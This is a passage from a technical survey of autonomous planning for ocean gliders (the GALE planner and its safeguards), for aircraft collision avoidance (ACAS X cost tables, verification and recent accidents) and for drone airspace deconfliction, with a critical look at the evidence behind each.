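4. It moves the glider in a straight line to the edge of the cell and repeats the calculation in the next one.
5. It reverses the vertical motion near the seabed or at the chosen depth limits, until the glider has finished its descents and climbs.

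The simulator ignores vertical currents, which the public forecast leaves out, and the short turns at the top and bottom of each climb.

The team fitted the size of the errors and the effect of the currents to earlier dives in the same areas. For each past dive, the simulator produced a cloud of possible surfacing points, which a statistical method turned into a smooth probability distribution. In simplified form, the tuning maximized

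$$J=\sum_i \log p(\text{actual position}_i)+\lambda_1\sum_i \log p(\text{actual duration}_i)-\lambda_2\sum_i \text{spread}_i$$

The first two terms reward a simulator that gives a high probability to what really happened. The last term penalizes wide clouds of points. Without it, tuning tended to produce a simulator that scattered points over a large area, which avoids very bad scores but gives the planner little information. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much duration and spread count. A program searched for the best settings over 500 rounds, using earlier results to choose what to try next.

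On the later deployments, the gliders surfaced an average of 1.4 km from the center of the simulated cloud in one area, and 1.6 km and 1.1 km in the other two. In the first area, that was more than half the average dive distance of 2.7 km. Darvariu and colleagues list several possible causes, including wrong forecasts, the simplified physics and differences between individual gliders.

Before tuning the simulator, the team removed dives that ended abnormally, dives with unusual speeds, and dives in which the glider surfaced more than 75 or 80 degrees off its heading. This excluded about 20% of the dives from one campaign and 5% from the other. The filtering probably helped the simulator match ordinary dives, but it also removed cases in which a current had carried the glider far off course, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

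### Three deployments

GALE was used in two campaigns. In MOGli (Met Office Glider), one glider collected data to improve the UK Met Office's ocean forecasts, which GALE used for planning. In eSWEETS³, two gliders, one north and one south of the Kincardine floating wind farm off Scotland, measured how the farm affects the surrounding sea. Each glider traveled back and forth between two points, and each crossing counts as a transect.

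| Deployment | Distance between points (km) | Transects | Days | Dives | Distance covered (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOGli | 17 | 41 | 42 | 343 | 665 |
| eSWEETS³ North | 10 | 20 | 27 | 150 | 173 |
| eSWEETS³ South | 10 | 23 | 22 | 147 | 207 |
| Total | | 84 | 91 | 640 | 1,045 |

The last column seems to measure progress between the points. The gliders travelled farther, roughly 2,500 km (the number of dives times their average length), because the tides pushed them far off the straight line.

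In MOGli, the planner and straight-to-goal steering alternated after every round trip. GALE sent the instructions in both cases, so the comparison tested only the choice of direction. In eSWEETS³, operational concerns required straight-to-goal steering for about the first two weeks. The planner then steered for two to four weeks, and the two methods alternated only for the final two weeks. A stormy period could therefore have favored one method.

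The team excluded transects in which GALE failed to produce a plan or the glider did not follow it, for example because of a software upgrade or an aborted dive. They do not report how many transects they excluded. Autonomous control ran for 58 days in the north and 42 in the south, but the table covers only 27 and 22 days, so exclusions and interruptions may have removed about half of the autonomous time.

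### Gains in the field and in simulation

| Deployment | Mean duration, straight-to-goal → planner (hours) | Mean path, straight-to-goal → planner (km) | Reduction in simulation (duration; path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOGli | 23.1 → 22.7 | 22.6 → 20.5 | 2.4%; 4.2% |
| eSWEETS³ North | 40.4 → 28.9 | 49.1 → 38.4 | 9.9%; 16.5% |
| eSWEETS³ South | 21.4 → 26.8 | 29.3 → 33.0 | 8.9%; 13.9% |

The planner shortened the path in MOGli, which was the only statistically significant gain in the field (p = 0.041, from 20 transects with straight-to-goal and 21 with the planner). Darvariu and colleagues report the reduction as 9.55%, although their printed averages differ by 9.1%. A shorter path is useful because scientists want measurements along a straight line. But the planner was minimizing time, and the 25 minutes it saved per transect could easily be due to chance.

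The one significant result is weak evidence, because it was just under the p = 0.05 threshold and the team made nine comparisons (duration, number of dives and path length in each of three deployments). If the planner made no difference, nine independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The real figure is lower because these measures overlap.

In eSWEETS³ North, the planner was 28% faster on average, and in the South it was 25% slower. With so few transects and such uneven conditions, neither figure is strong evidence of how well the planner works.

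The evidence for a time saving therefore comes from simulation, where the team ran each method 1,000 times on each of nine scenarios taken from the deployments. The planner reduced the average duration in all nine. But every transfer of instructions succeeded in these runs, and the team evaluated the planner's choices with the same simulator the planner had used to search for them. The test therefore shows that the search works when its model is accurate, but at sea the model was typically off by more than a kilometer per dive.

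The simulations and the field trials also used different criteria for ending a transect. A simulated glider had to surface within the goal radius. In the eSWEETS³ campaign, only 32% of transects ended that way. Another 46% ended when the glider, still underwater, estimated that it had reached the goal, and 22% ended under a special rule for gliders that had drifted out of their area.

### Three safeguards

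Instructions reach a glider by satellite, and in preliminary deployments only about 89% of transfers succeeded. At that rate, around 70 of the 640 dives would have begun with old instructions. GALE therefore sends a list of waypoints that covers about a day. The first waypoint is up to 7 km away in the direction the planner chose, and the backup waypoints after it lead straight to the current goal and, if necessary, on to the next.

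The waypoint list keeps a glider from running out of instructions, but an old list can send it the wrong way. If a current carries the glider past the first waypoint and the next transfer fails, the glider may turn back toward that waypoint. Darvariu and colleagues note that this affects the planner more than straight-to-goal, because the planner's waypoints often lie off to one side. The planner's corrections therefore make the glider depend more on an unreliable link.

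The second safeguard limits control settings, such as the angle and depth of a dive. Pilots approve a few complete sets that have worked at sea, and GALE can use only those. In these campaigns it used one set per mission.

The loss of the glider SG522 near Antarctica in February 2012 shows how settings that are sensible individually can fail in combination. Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*, explain that a pilot wanted to keep the glider away from drifting sea ice, so new commands told it both to surface and to call by satellite only after every second dive. But it surfaced after odd-numbered dives and called after even-numbered ones, when it was still 5 m underwater. Nobody recovered it. A planner free to combine settings could make the same mistake. The drawback of the restriction is that GALE cannot choose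 more powerful settings when the current is strong.

The third safeguard was for eSWEETS³, where a drifting glider could enter the wind farm or a shipping lane. The team drew a safety polygon around each working area. If a glider surfaced outside it, GALE overrode the planner and sent the glider toward the center. This happened 27 times in the north (after about one surfacing in five) and 4 times in the south.

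The polygon resembles the run-time assurance used on spacecraft and aircraft, but it acts only after the glider has crossed its edge. The planner's search does not take the polygon into account. A glider moving at 0.3 m/s through the water, with a current of 0.2 m/s behind it, could travel 7.2 km in a four-hour dive before anyone learned where it was. To guarantee safety, the edge of the polygon would have to be at least that far from any danger, and twice as far to allow for one failed transfer.

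Corrections also travel over the same satellite link as everything else, so if 11% of transfers failed, about 3 of the 27 corrections in the north would not have arrived on the first attempt. Even if a correction arrives, a glider that moves at 0.3 m/s cannot return against a stronger current.

*A Digital Twin Ocean* (Partridge, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 project in which up to three gliders searched for algal blooms in the English Channel. The planner kept waypoints 5 km inside the edge of the working area, and human pilots checked each set before sending it. Strong currents still carried gliders outside the area, and operators sometimes used onboard thrusters to bring them back. When no new plan was ready, the gliders repeated the previous day's waypoints.

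GALE's operators gradually stopped approving each plan. At first, GALE planned for a "shadow" glider that copied the real one's reports, and pilots inspected the results without using them. Later, pilots checked GALE's instructions and sent them by hand. GALE then took control during working hours, and finally around the clock, with pilots monitoring it.

### Efficiency and safety

During the campaigns, GALE ran for weeks without routine intervention, and pilots reported that it reduced their workload. Darvariu and colleagues mention no lost gliders, but three deployments without a loss would also be likely under ordinary piloting. Brito and colleagues report ten losses in 205 European glider missions, or about 5%. At that rate, three missions would all end without a loss 86% of the time. It would take about 60 missions without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 5%.

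Even over 60 missions, losses would reflect the gliders' reliability more than the planner's quality. Of the ten losses, investigators suspected communication faults in three, battery or power faults in two and a ship collision in one, and traced one to commands. The other three remain unexplained. Better steering might prevent a collision but would not fix a communication fault.

Surfacings outside the polygon would be a more sensitive measure because they are common enough to compare. But the published counts do not separate surfacings under the planner from those under straight-to-goal, or show how far they were from the wind farm or the nearest shipping lane. A safety comparison would also have to include transects with aborted dives, although leaving them out makes sense when comparing travel times.

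A more efficient route may also be safer, since a shorter trip means less time among ships. But it can be more dangerous if the fastest current runs toward a hazard. Darvariu and colleagues propose adding forbidden areas to the planning problem. The planner could then reject a direction if, say, more than 1 in 1,000 simulated dives ended in a shipping lane. The simulator would need to predict rare outcomes accurately, as well as typical ones. Its fit was much worse in the strong tides of eSWEETS³ than in MOGli, and the low scores suggest that some gliders there surfaced well outside the cloud of simulated positions.

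## Avoiding mid-air collisions with decisions computed in advance

GALE can search for several minutes while a glider waits at the surface. Pilots on a collision course have less than a minute, so the designers of ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, solved a Markov decision process beforehand and stored the result as a table of numbers. In flight, the software only looks up which maneuver has the best score.

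ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners carry worldwide. Both are last resorts, used when planning before take-off and instructions from controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. TCAS probably contributed to this drop, along with better radar, training and procedures.

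### How TCAS chooses a maneuver

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their identity and altitude. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon come too close, it issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It picks the maneuver in two steps:

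1. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point.
2. It projects several maneuvers in that direction and picks the mildest one that leaves enough distance, for example 400 feet. If leveling off would leave 250 feet and descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave 450, it advises the descent.

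TCAS adds many hand-written rules to these steps, and changing one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. The straight-line projection also causes unnecessary alerts. If an aircraft is climbing quickly but is about to level off 1,000 feet below another, TCAS may issue an advisory because it projects that the climb will continue.

### The price of an alert

The MDP behind ACAS X assigns a large cost to a collision and a small cost to an advisory, with further costs for strengthening or reversing one. Suppose a collision costs 1 and an alert 0.01:

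| Collision risk without alert | Collision risk with alert | Cost of silence | Cost of alert | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 | Alert |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 | Silence |

An alert is justified only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.01, which implies that the designers would accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one collision. In the lower row, an alert would remove seven-eighths of the risk, but that is a reduction of only 0.007. If the designers cut the penalty for an alert to 0.005, alerting in the lower row would have an expected total penalty of 0.006, compared with 0.008 for not alerting, and would become the better choice.

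Needless alerts are dangerous because they distract pilots and make them trust the system less. Reducing these alerts can justify tolerating some avoidable risk of collision. The MDP does not model the loss of trust, so the penalty for issuing an alert has to account for it.

The designers adjusted these costs over 15 months rather than deriving them from the value of a life. They used simulations to see how each version changed the number of near misses and alerts, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations all had an interest in the balance between the two. Explicit costs make this trade-off easier to inspect than hundreds of rules do, but seeing their effect requires simulating the whole system.

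### Filling the table backward

ACAS X has separate tables for vertical and horizontal maneuvers.

| Part of the state | Vertical table | Horizontal table |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Height difference | Distance; direction to the other aircraft |
| Motion | Both vertical speeds | Both horizontal speeds; relative heading |
| Time τ | Seconds until horizontal separation is lost | Seconds until vertical separation is lost |
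| Memory | Previous advisory | Previous advisory |

The single number τ replaces all the motion that a table's maneuvers cannot affect, which keeps the table small enough to compute. A table with 40 height differences, 25 values for each aircraft's vertical speed, 40 values of τ and 17 previous advisories would still have 17 million states. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the vertical actions are 16 advisories and "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot doesn't need to do anything.

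In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random and the pilot's response time varies. The computation starts at τ = 0, where the penalty for each state is known, and works backward one second at a time with the Bellman equation. The table stores the expected penalty for every action, not only the best one.

As a small example, suppose the aircraft collide if they are at the same height at τ = 0. Without an advisory, the height difference stays the same with probability 0.5 and changes by one step up or down with probability 0.25 each. With a "climb" advisory, the pilot's aircraft rises by one step with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays where it is. A "descend" advisory works the same way downward. A collision carries a penalty of 1, and each second of advice carries a penalty of 0.01.

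| Own height relative to the other aircraft | Cost at τ = 1: silence; climb | Cost at τ = 2: silence; climb |
|---|---|---|
| Same height | 0.5; **0.26** | 0.135; **0.0825** |
| One step above | 0.25; **0.01** | 0.07; **0.0125** |
| Two steps above | **0**; 0.01 | **0.0025**; 0.01 |

For the lower right entry, if the system gives no alert, the aircraft has a 0.25 probability of ending up one step above the other aircraft. The best choice from there has a cost of 0.01, so the expected cost is 0.0025. Giving no alert has a lower expected cost than alerting because the system can still alert a second later. TCAS does not calculate what it could do later.

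Katz and colleagues describe two situations in which an optimized table gives no alert although a collision looks likely. When the aircraft are at nearly the same height and still some distance apart, it can be better to wait until it is clear which one will pass above. When they are so close that no maneuver can help, an alert adds a penalty without lowering the risk. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on how quickly the model assumes a pilot can react.

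### Reading the table with uncertain sensors

The table assumes an exact state, whereas radio measurements contain errors. The tracking software therefore passes on several possible states with a probability for each, and ACAS X averages the costs using these probabilities as weights. Suppose the other aircraft is either slightly above or slightly below:

| Action | Cost if it is above | Cost if it is below | Average if "above" has probability 0.6 | Average if "above" has probability 0.8 |
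|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.080** | 0.080 |
| Climb | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.128 | 0.164 |
| Descend | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.092 | **0.056** |

The best-rated choice is to wait when the evidence is weak and to descend when it is better. This method, called QMDP, takes very little computing time, but its stored ratings assume perfect knowledge from the next second on, so it can underestimate how long the uncertainty will last.

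Software in the aircraft then adds "online costs" for factors the MDP leaves out. For example, a large cost on descending near the ground rules out advice to descend there, and the table doesn't have to be recomputed. If several aircraft are close, ACAS X finds each maneuver's highest cost against any of them and picks the maneuver whose highest cost is lowest.

### Agreeing on different directions

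Two aircraft that both climb may still collide. To prevent this, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a restriction, such as "do not climb". In flight, the second aircraft adds a large penalty to every forbidden maneuver and picks the allowed maneuver with the lowest total penalty. ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS, so the two systems can coordinate.

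Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft that meet head-on should turn the same way, such as both to their own right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination of turns depends on the details. The version for large drones has a second table, computed from another MDP whose actions are the messages.

Coordinated TCAS advisories can fail to keep two aircraft apart if one pilot doesn't follow them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory. Procedures now give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions, and a controller who learns that a pilot is following an advisory must stop giving that aircraft instructions for separation.

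### Versions and their status

| Version | Aircraft | Advisories | Standard in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Vertical | DO-385A |
| ACAS Xo | Airliners on parallel approaches or keeping apart by sight | Vertical, with fewer unwanted alerts | DO-385A |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Vertical and horizontal | DO-386 |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Vertical and horizontal | DO-396 |
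| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Vertical and horizontal | In draft |

The standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, and the FAA accepted it in 2020. However, Maggard reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) that no manufacturer had applied for approval of a product. European rules still required TCAS, so Boeing and Airbus had little reason to install a system that their customers could not use in Europe. Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

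The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that no ACAS Xa unit was in operation in January 2026. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but the NTSB's account is more convincing because its investigators examined which equipment was available. A few units may have been installed since then, but TCAS probably still protects almost all airliners in late 2026. Neither the United States nor Europe requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

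The drone versions are further from deployment. As of April 2025, neither was approved for European airspace. In the United States, Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA's new radar standards, which took effect in February 2026, include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu. However, there seems to be no public record of either version in routine service.

### Simulated encounters and flight tests

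Mid-air collisions are too rare to compare systems by counting them. Researchers instead simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\Pr(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{\Pr(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

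Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft carried it, and by about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) if both did and the pilots followed its instructions.

For ACAS Xa, the NTSB cites FAA studies that found a 20% improvement in safety over TCAS and 65% fewer alerts. The designers therefore seem to have used most of the gain to reduce alerts. A lower penalty for each alert would probably have improved safety more and reduced alerts less. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also reports that prototypes less often reversed their advice or sent aircraft through each other's altitude.

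The simulated encounters come from statistical models of real radar tracks, including nine months of data from much of the continental United States. If a near miss occurs once in a billion encounters, even billions of simulations will contain only a few. Importance sampling simulates dangerous encounters more often and then corrects for this in the results. If a simulator produces a type of encounter 1,000 times too often, each near miss of that type counts as one-thousandth of a near miss. The accuracy of the result depends on the encounter model, which may not include new kinds of aircraft or routes.

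Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely ways a system could fail instead of estimating how often failures occur. A reinforcement-learning program controls the random events in a simulation, such as the other aircraft's accelerations, and receives a reward when a plausible sequence leads to a near miss. Engineers can then examine each failure and change the costs or the table.

The developers of ACAS Xa also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. The aircraft always stayed a safe distance apart, so the flights could check the simulator and the pilots' reactions but not the collision rate. A nine-month evaluation followed, with airline pilots on ordinary flights across the United States. It led to changes in the traffic advisories and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

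### Proving when advice is safe

A simulation covers many encounters, but a proof can cover all those that meet its assumptions. Suppose another aircraft flies level, *h* feet above, and will arrive in *t* seconds. ACAS X advises a climb at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), and the pilot responds after 5 seconds and reaches that speed at once. The aircraft avoids a near miss if

$$\lvert 25\,(t-5)-h\rvert>100$$

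With *t* = 20, the aircraft climbs 375 feet. It passes 175 feet over the other aircraft if that one starts 200 feet above it, but only 75 feet over if the other starts 300 feet above, which makes the advice unsafe in the second case.

In *A formally verified hybrid system for the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish conditions of this kind for more realistic motion. They then checked the advice of an ACAS X version still in development against these conditions and found states in which it did not meet them. An optimized table can contain such states because it minimizes an average penalty and approximates continuous motion with a grid of points.

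The published standard may not have the faults found in that comparison, because the developers kept revising the table until 2018. It is unclear which revisions, if any, came from the proofs. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* extends the method to encounters in which the other aircraft also maneuvers, treating the two aircraft as players in a game. This removes an important assumption, but a proof still does not cover a pilot who responds later than the model allows.

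### Replacing the table with neural networks

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explains that the horizontal table for large drones has seven state variables and is too large for much of the certified computer hardware in aircraft. In *Deep neural network compression for aircraft collision avoidance systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2019) trained neural networks to reproduce the table's values in about one-thousandth of the storage.

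A network only approximates the table. If the table gives costs of 0.020 for a left turn and 0.021 for a right turn, an error of 0.002 can reverse the choice. That may not matter when both turns are safe, but a similar error could also cause the network to issue no advisory when the table calls for a turn. Testing the network at every point in the table would not rule out such errors, since aircraft can also be between those points.

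Verification tools therefore search for any input, within a given range, that makes a network break a stated rule. For example, the network must advise a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. Each unit in these networks either passes on its input (active) or outputs zero (inactive). With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, too many to try one by one. A tool called Reluplex rules out large groups of combinations at once.

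In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that networks based on ACAS Xu satisfied several rules. Reluplex also found an input for which a network broke another rule and gave different advice from the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

An encounter between aircraft can end unsafely even if the advice is correct at each moment. In *Guaranteeing safety for neural network-based aircraft collision avoidance systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) therefore calculated every position that two aircraft could reach while following a network's advice. They proved that simplified systems modeled on ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's accelerations stayed within narrow limits. With wider limits, some encounters could become unsafe, but they showed that lowering the penalty for issuing an alert could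 restore the guarantee. The networks remain a research project, and the ACAS X standards still use tables.

### Missing transponders and alerts near the ground

Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa can issue a resolution advisory against an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil and 154 people died. The business jet's transponder had stopped working, which also disabled its TCAS, and the crew did not know that the transponder was off. ACAS Xa warns pilots if the transponder switches to standby unexpectedly. The FAA now counts a missing advisory as a hazardous failure, whereas its earlier equipment standards listed only the loss of the whole function.

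The collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on January 29, 2025, showed a different limit. An Army helicopter hit PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet about to land, at night, and all 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The helicopter had no TCAS, but its transponder was working. The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic," about 20 seconds before the collision. Airline pilots learn not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone, and this one did not indicate where to look.

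No resolution advisory followed because TCAS blocks these advisories below 900 feet above the ground during descent. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes this cutoff as a trade-off to limit nuisance alerts. When engineers set it, TCAS could not reliably distinguish aircraft waiting on the ground from aircraft in the air. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the cutoff.

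MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with other equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varied sensor errors:

| Equipment | Result compared with the jet's actual TCAS |
|---|---|
| TCAS with a cutoff of 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa with its current cutoff | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier; no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa with a cutoff of 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
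| ACAS Xr in the helicopter; TCAS unchanged in the jet | Risk more than 50% lower |

ACAS Xa has the same cutoff as TCAS and gives no alerts near the ground, so the pilots would not have received the table's advice, however good it was. Lowering the cutoff accounts for much of the improvement, even with the old TCAS rules.

The simulated pilots always followed a resolution advisory after 5 seconds, but real crews close to landing might not. The runs also covered only one encounter, so they do not show how many nuisance alerts a lower cutoff would cause at busy airports.

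The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was "ineffective in preventing the collision" because of its alert criteria and cutoff. It recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to study whether a lower cutoff is feasible and, if so, to require it. For helicopters, it called for finishing the ACAS Xr standard and then requiring ACAS Xr in the busiest airspace. The NTSB objected that the ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, would require the cutoff study but would not fully implement its recommendations.

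A display using ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position, is a simpler improvement than a better table and might have given the crew more time than one. The NTSB calculated that such a display would have announced the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height 59 seconds before the collision. These displays do not recommend maneuvers, but the pilots would have had 40 more seconds to find the helicopter. The NTSB wants traffic advisories to include those three details too.

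TCAS alerts had also indicated danger before the accident. Ground receivers picked up about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Before the collision, nobody was actively monitoring these data for risk, and helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had triggered them. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

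## Delivery and survey drones: planning around obstacles and other operators

Delivery drones spend their whole flights close to the ground, among trees, cables and cranes, where collision avoidance systems for airliners give no alerts. They also fly without a controller to keep them apart. Their safety depends heavily on plans made before take-off and on the maps used to make them.

### From order to landing

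Suppose a customer orders medicine and a drone carries it 3 km. Delivery companies publish little about their software, but the work typically divides as follows:

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a route | Map of obstacles and closed airspace; address; battery charge | Route and schedule | AI planning |
| Check it against other flights | Airspace that other operators have reserved | Acceptance, or a list of overlaps | Fixed geometric rules |
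| Resolve an overlap | The list of overlaps | Later departure, or another route or height | AI planning, or a fixed rule such as a delay |
| Replan in the air | Position, wind, new closures | New route, which needs another check | AI planning, then the same fixed rules |
| Choose an emergency landing place | Camera images; approved sites; remaining charge | Landing place | Image recognition and fixed rules |

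A common method for the first step is A\* search, which divides the map into cells and always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here *g*(*n*) is the cost of the route to cell *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance. A route that has covered 1.2 km and has an estimated 2.0 km left scores 3.2, so the search extends it before one that scores 0.9 + 2.6 = 3.5. If *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, A\* finds the cheapest route on the map. That route can pass through an obstacle missing from the map, because the obstacle adds nothing to the route's cost.

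Amazon's MK30 drone picks an emergency landing place with its onboard perception system, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test of Amazon's emergency landing function in Oregon. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, but hit the cart. After landing, it rose again unexpectedly, started to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB blamed the MK30's failure to keep clear of the cart. The MK30 hit the cart while responding to the other drone, a problem that tests with one hazard at a time would not reveal.

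### Reserving a volume of airspace and time

Strategic deconfliction removes conflicts between planned flights before take-off. US operators use a standard called ASTM F3548-21, which lets different companies' software exchange flight plans. Each operator works through a service supplier, which may be its own software or another company's. The FAA outlines the operator's part, and Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, explains how the suppliers coordinate:

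1. The operator chooses an area and a time slot. The planned flight becomes one or more boxes of airspace, each with a start and an end time.
2. The supplier asks a shared directory which other flights are nearby and gets the details from their suppliers.
3. It checks whether any boxes overlap.
4. If none do, the supplier registers the flight, and later requests have to avoid it.
5. If some do, the later flight has to change its route, height or departure time, unless it has higher priority.

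Sometimes two operators can instead agree to share the overlap, as NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* notes.

Two boxes A and B conflict only if they overlap in all four dimensions, which means that for each of *x*, *y*, height and time,

$$\max(A_{\text{start}},B_{\text{start}})<\min(A_{\text{end}},B_{\text{end}})$$

Suppose flight A heads east at 15 m/s and flight B heads north at the same speed. Their routes cross at a point that A reaches 100 seconds after 10:00 and B reaches 60 seconds later. Each flight reserves a 300 m long box around that point for the 20 seconds it takes to fly through, plus a time margin before and after.

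| Dimension | Flight A | Flight B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west (m) | 1,350 to 1,650 | 1,470 to 1,530 | Yes |
| North–south (m) | −30 to 30 | −150 to 150 | Yes |
| Height (m) | 45 to 75 | 45 to 75 | Yes |
| Time with a 15-second margin (s) | 75 to 125 | 135 to 185 | No |
| Time with a 30-second margin (s) | 60 to 140 | 120 to 200 | Yes |

Both flights can go ahead as planned with the smaller margin, but with the larger one B has to leave 20 seconds later or fly at another height, even though the original plans would keep the drones the same distance apart in either case.

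Larger margins also limit how many flights can use the crossing:

| Reservation for each flight | Time the crossing is blocked (s) | Most flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, 15-second margins | 50 | 72 |
| 20 seconds, 30-second margins | 80 | 45 |
| 20 seconds, 60-second margins | 140 | 25 |
| Whole 200-second flight as one box, 30-second margins | 260 | 13 |

Width matters in the same way. A strip of airspace 1,200 m wide has room for 20 parallel routes if each box is 60 m wide, but only 8 if each is 150 m wide.

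Vitale, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes*, cite earlier work in which finer reservations nearly doubled the share of missions accepted. Their own method predicts the drone's position at each moment and draws a circle that contains it with 95% probability. If the uncertainty is the same in every horizontal direction, with a standard deviation of σ, the radius is

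$$r=\sqrt{5.99}\,\sigma\approx 2.45\,\sigma$$

With σ = 5 m, the radius is about 12 m. An optimization program then covers all the circles with the smallest set of timed rectangles. In simulations, this reserved less airspace than a conventional rule. But the 95% applies to each moment separately, so the chance that the drone leaves its reserved airspace at some point during the flight can be much higher than 5%.

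The ASTM standard also allows drones to be outside their planned boxes some of the time. Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation* reports a safety benefit in simulations that use the standard's 95% conformance rate. If two drones were each inside their boxes 95% of the time, independently of each other, both would be inside about 90% of the time. Operators therefore need further protection in flight. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) lists two more layers, short-range coordination between drones and onboard collision avoidance, but finds that current plans do not define the messages drones would need to coordinate. ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, could provide the collision avoidance.

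Under the standard, each operator resolves its own conflicts. A solver could instead plan many flights together. *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (2026) tests answer set programming, in which engineers write the rules and a general-purpose program searches for a schedule that meets them all. In the tests, which were all simulations, it was faster than a rival method, constraint programming, on problems with fewer flights and narrower time intervals.

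### When many flights replan at once

A drone that strays from its reservation in strong wind needs a new plan quickly. Jessen, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated such a flight during a sudden airspace closure that forced 40 other flights to replan. If the drone did not get a new plan accepted within 60 seconds, it had to declare an emergency procedure, which could end the flight early.

When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest 5% of conflict checks took nearly 30 seconds or more. That was half the time available, which also had to cover the search for a route, the operator's approval and the transmission to the drone.

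The delay came from a race condition, the kind of timing fault that had stopped the Remote Agent. The directory accepts a flight only if its supplier has checked the latest set of reservations. If another supplier registers a flight during the check, the first supplier has to start its check again. In the simulation, suppliers gave up after five attempts. In the worst case, ten simultaneous checks could therefore end with five of the ten flights rejected, even if no boxes overlapped.

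This rule prevents two suppliers from reserving the same airspace at the same moment, but it favors the supplier with the faster connection. When Jessen slowed one supplier's link to the directory, the system began accepting a competing flight that it had always rejected before. Jessen recommends some form of synchronization or priority. A queue that gave priority to drones already in the air would address the more dangerous problem.

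### Results from Texas and Italy

The first commercial flights in the United States to use this kind of automatic coordination took place in the Dallas area in June 2024. Butterworth-Hayes's *One year on* reports no major safety incidents in the following year. A few system failures at companies still qualifying for the network prevented other operators from getting new flights authorized. Blocking new authorizations is safe for drones still on the ground, but it can leave a drone in flight without a new plan.

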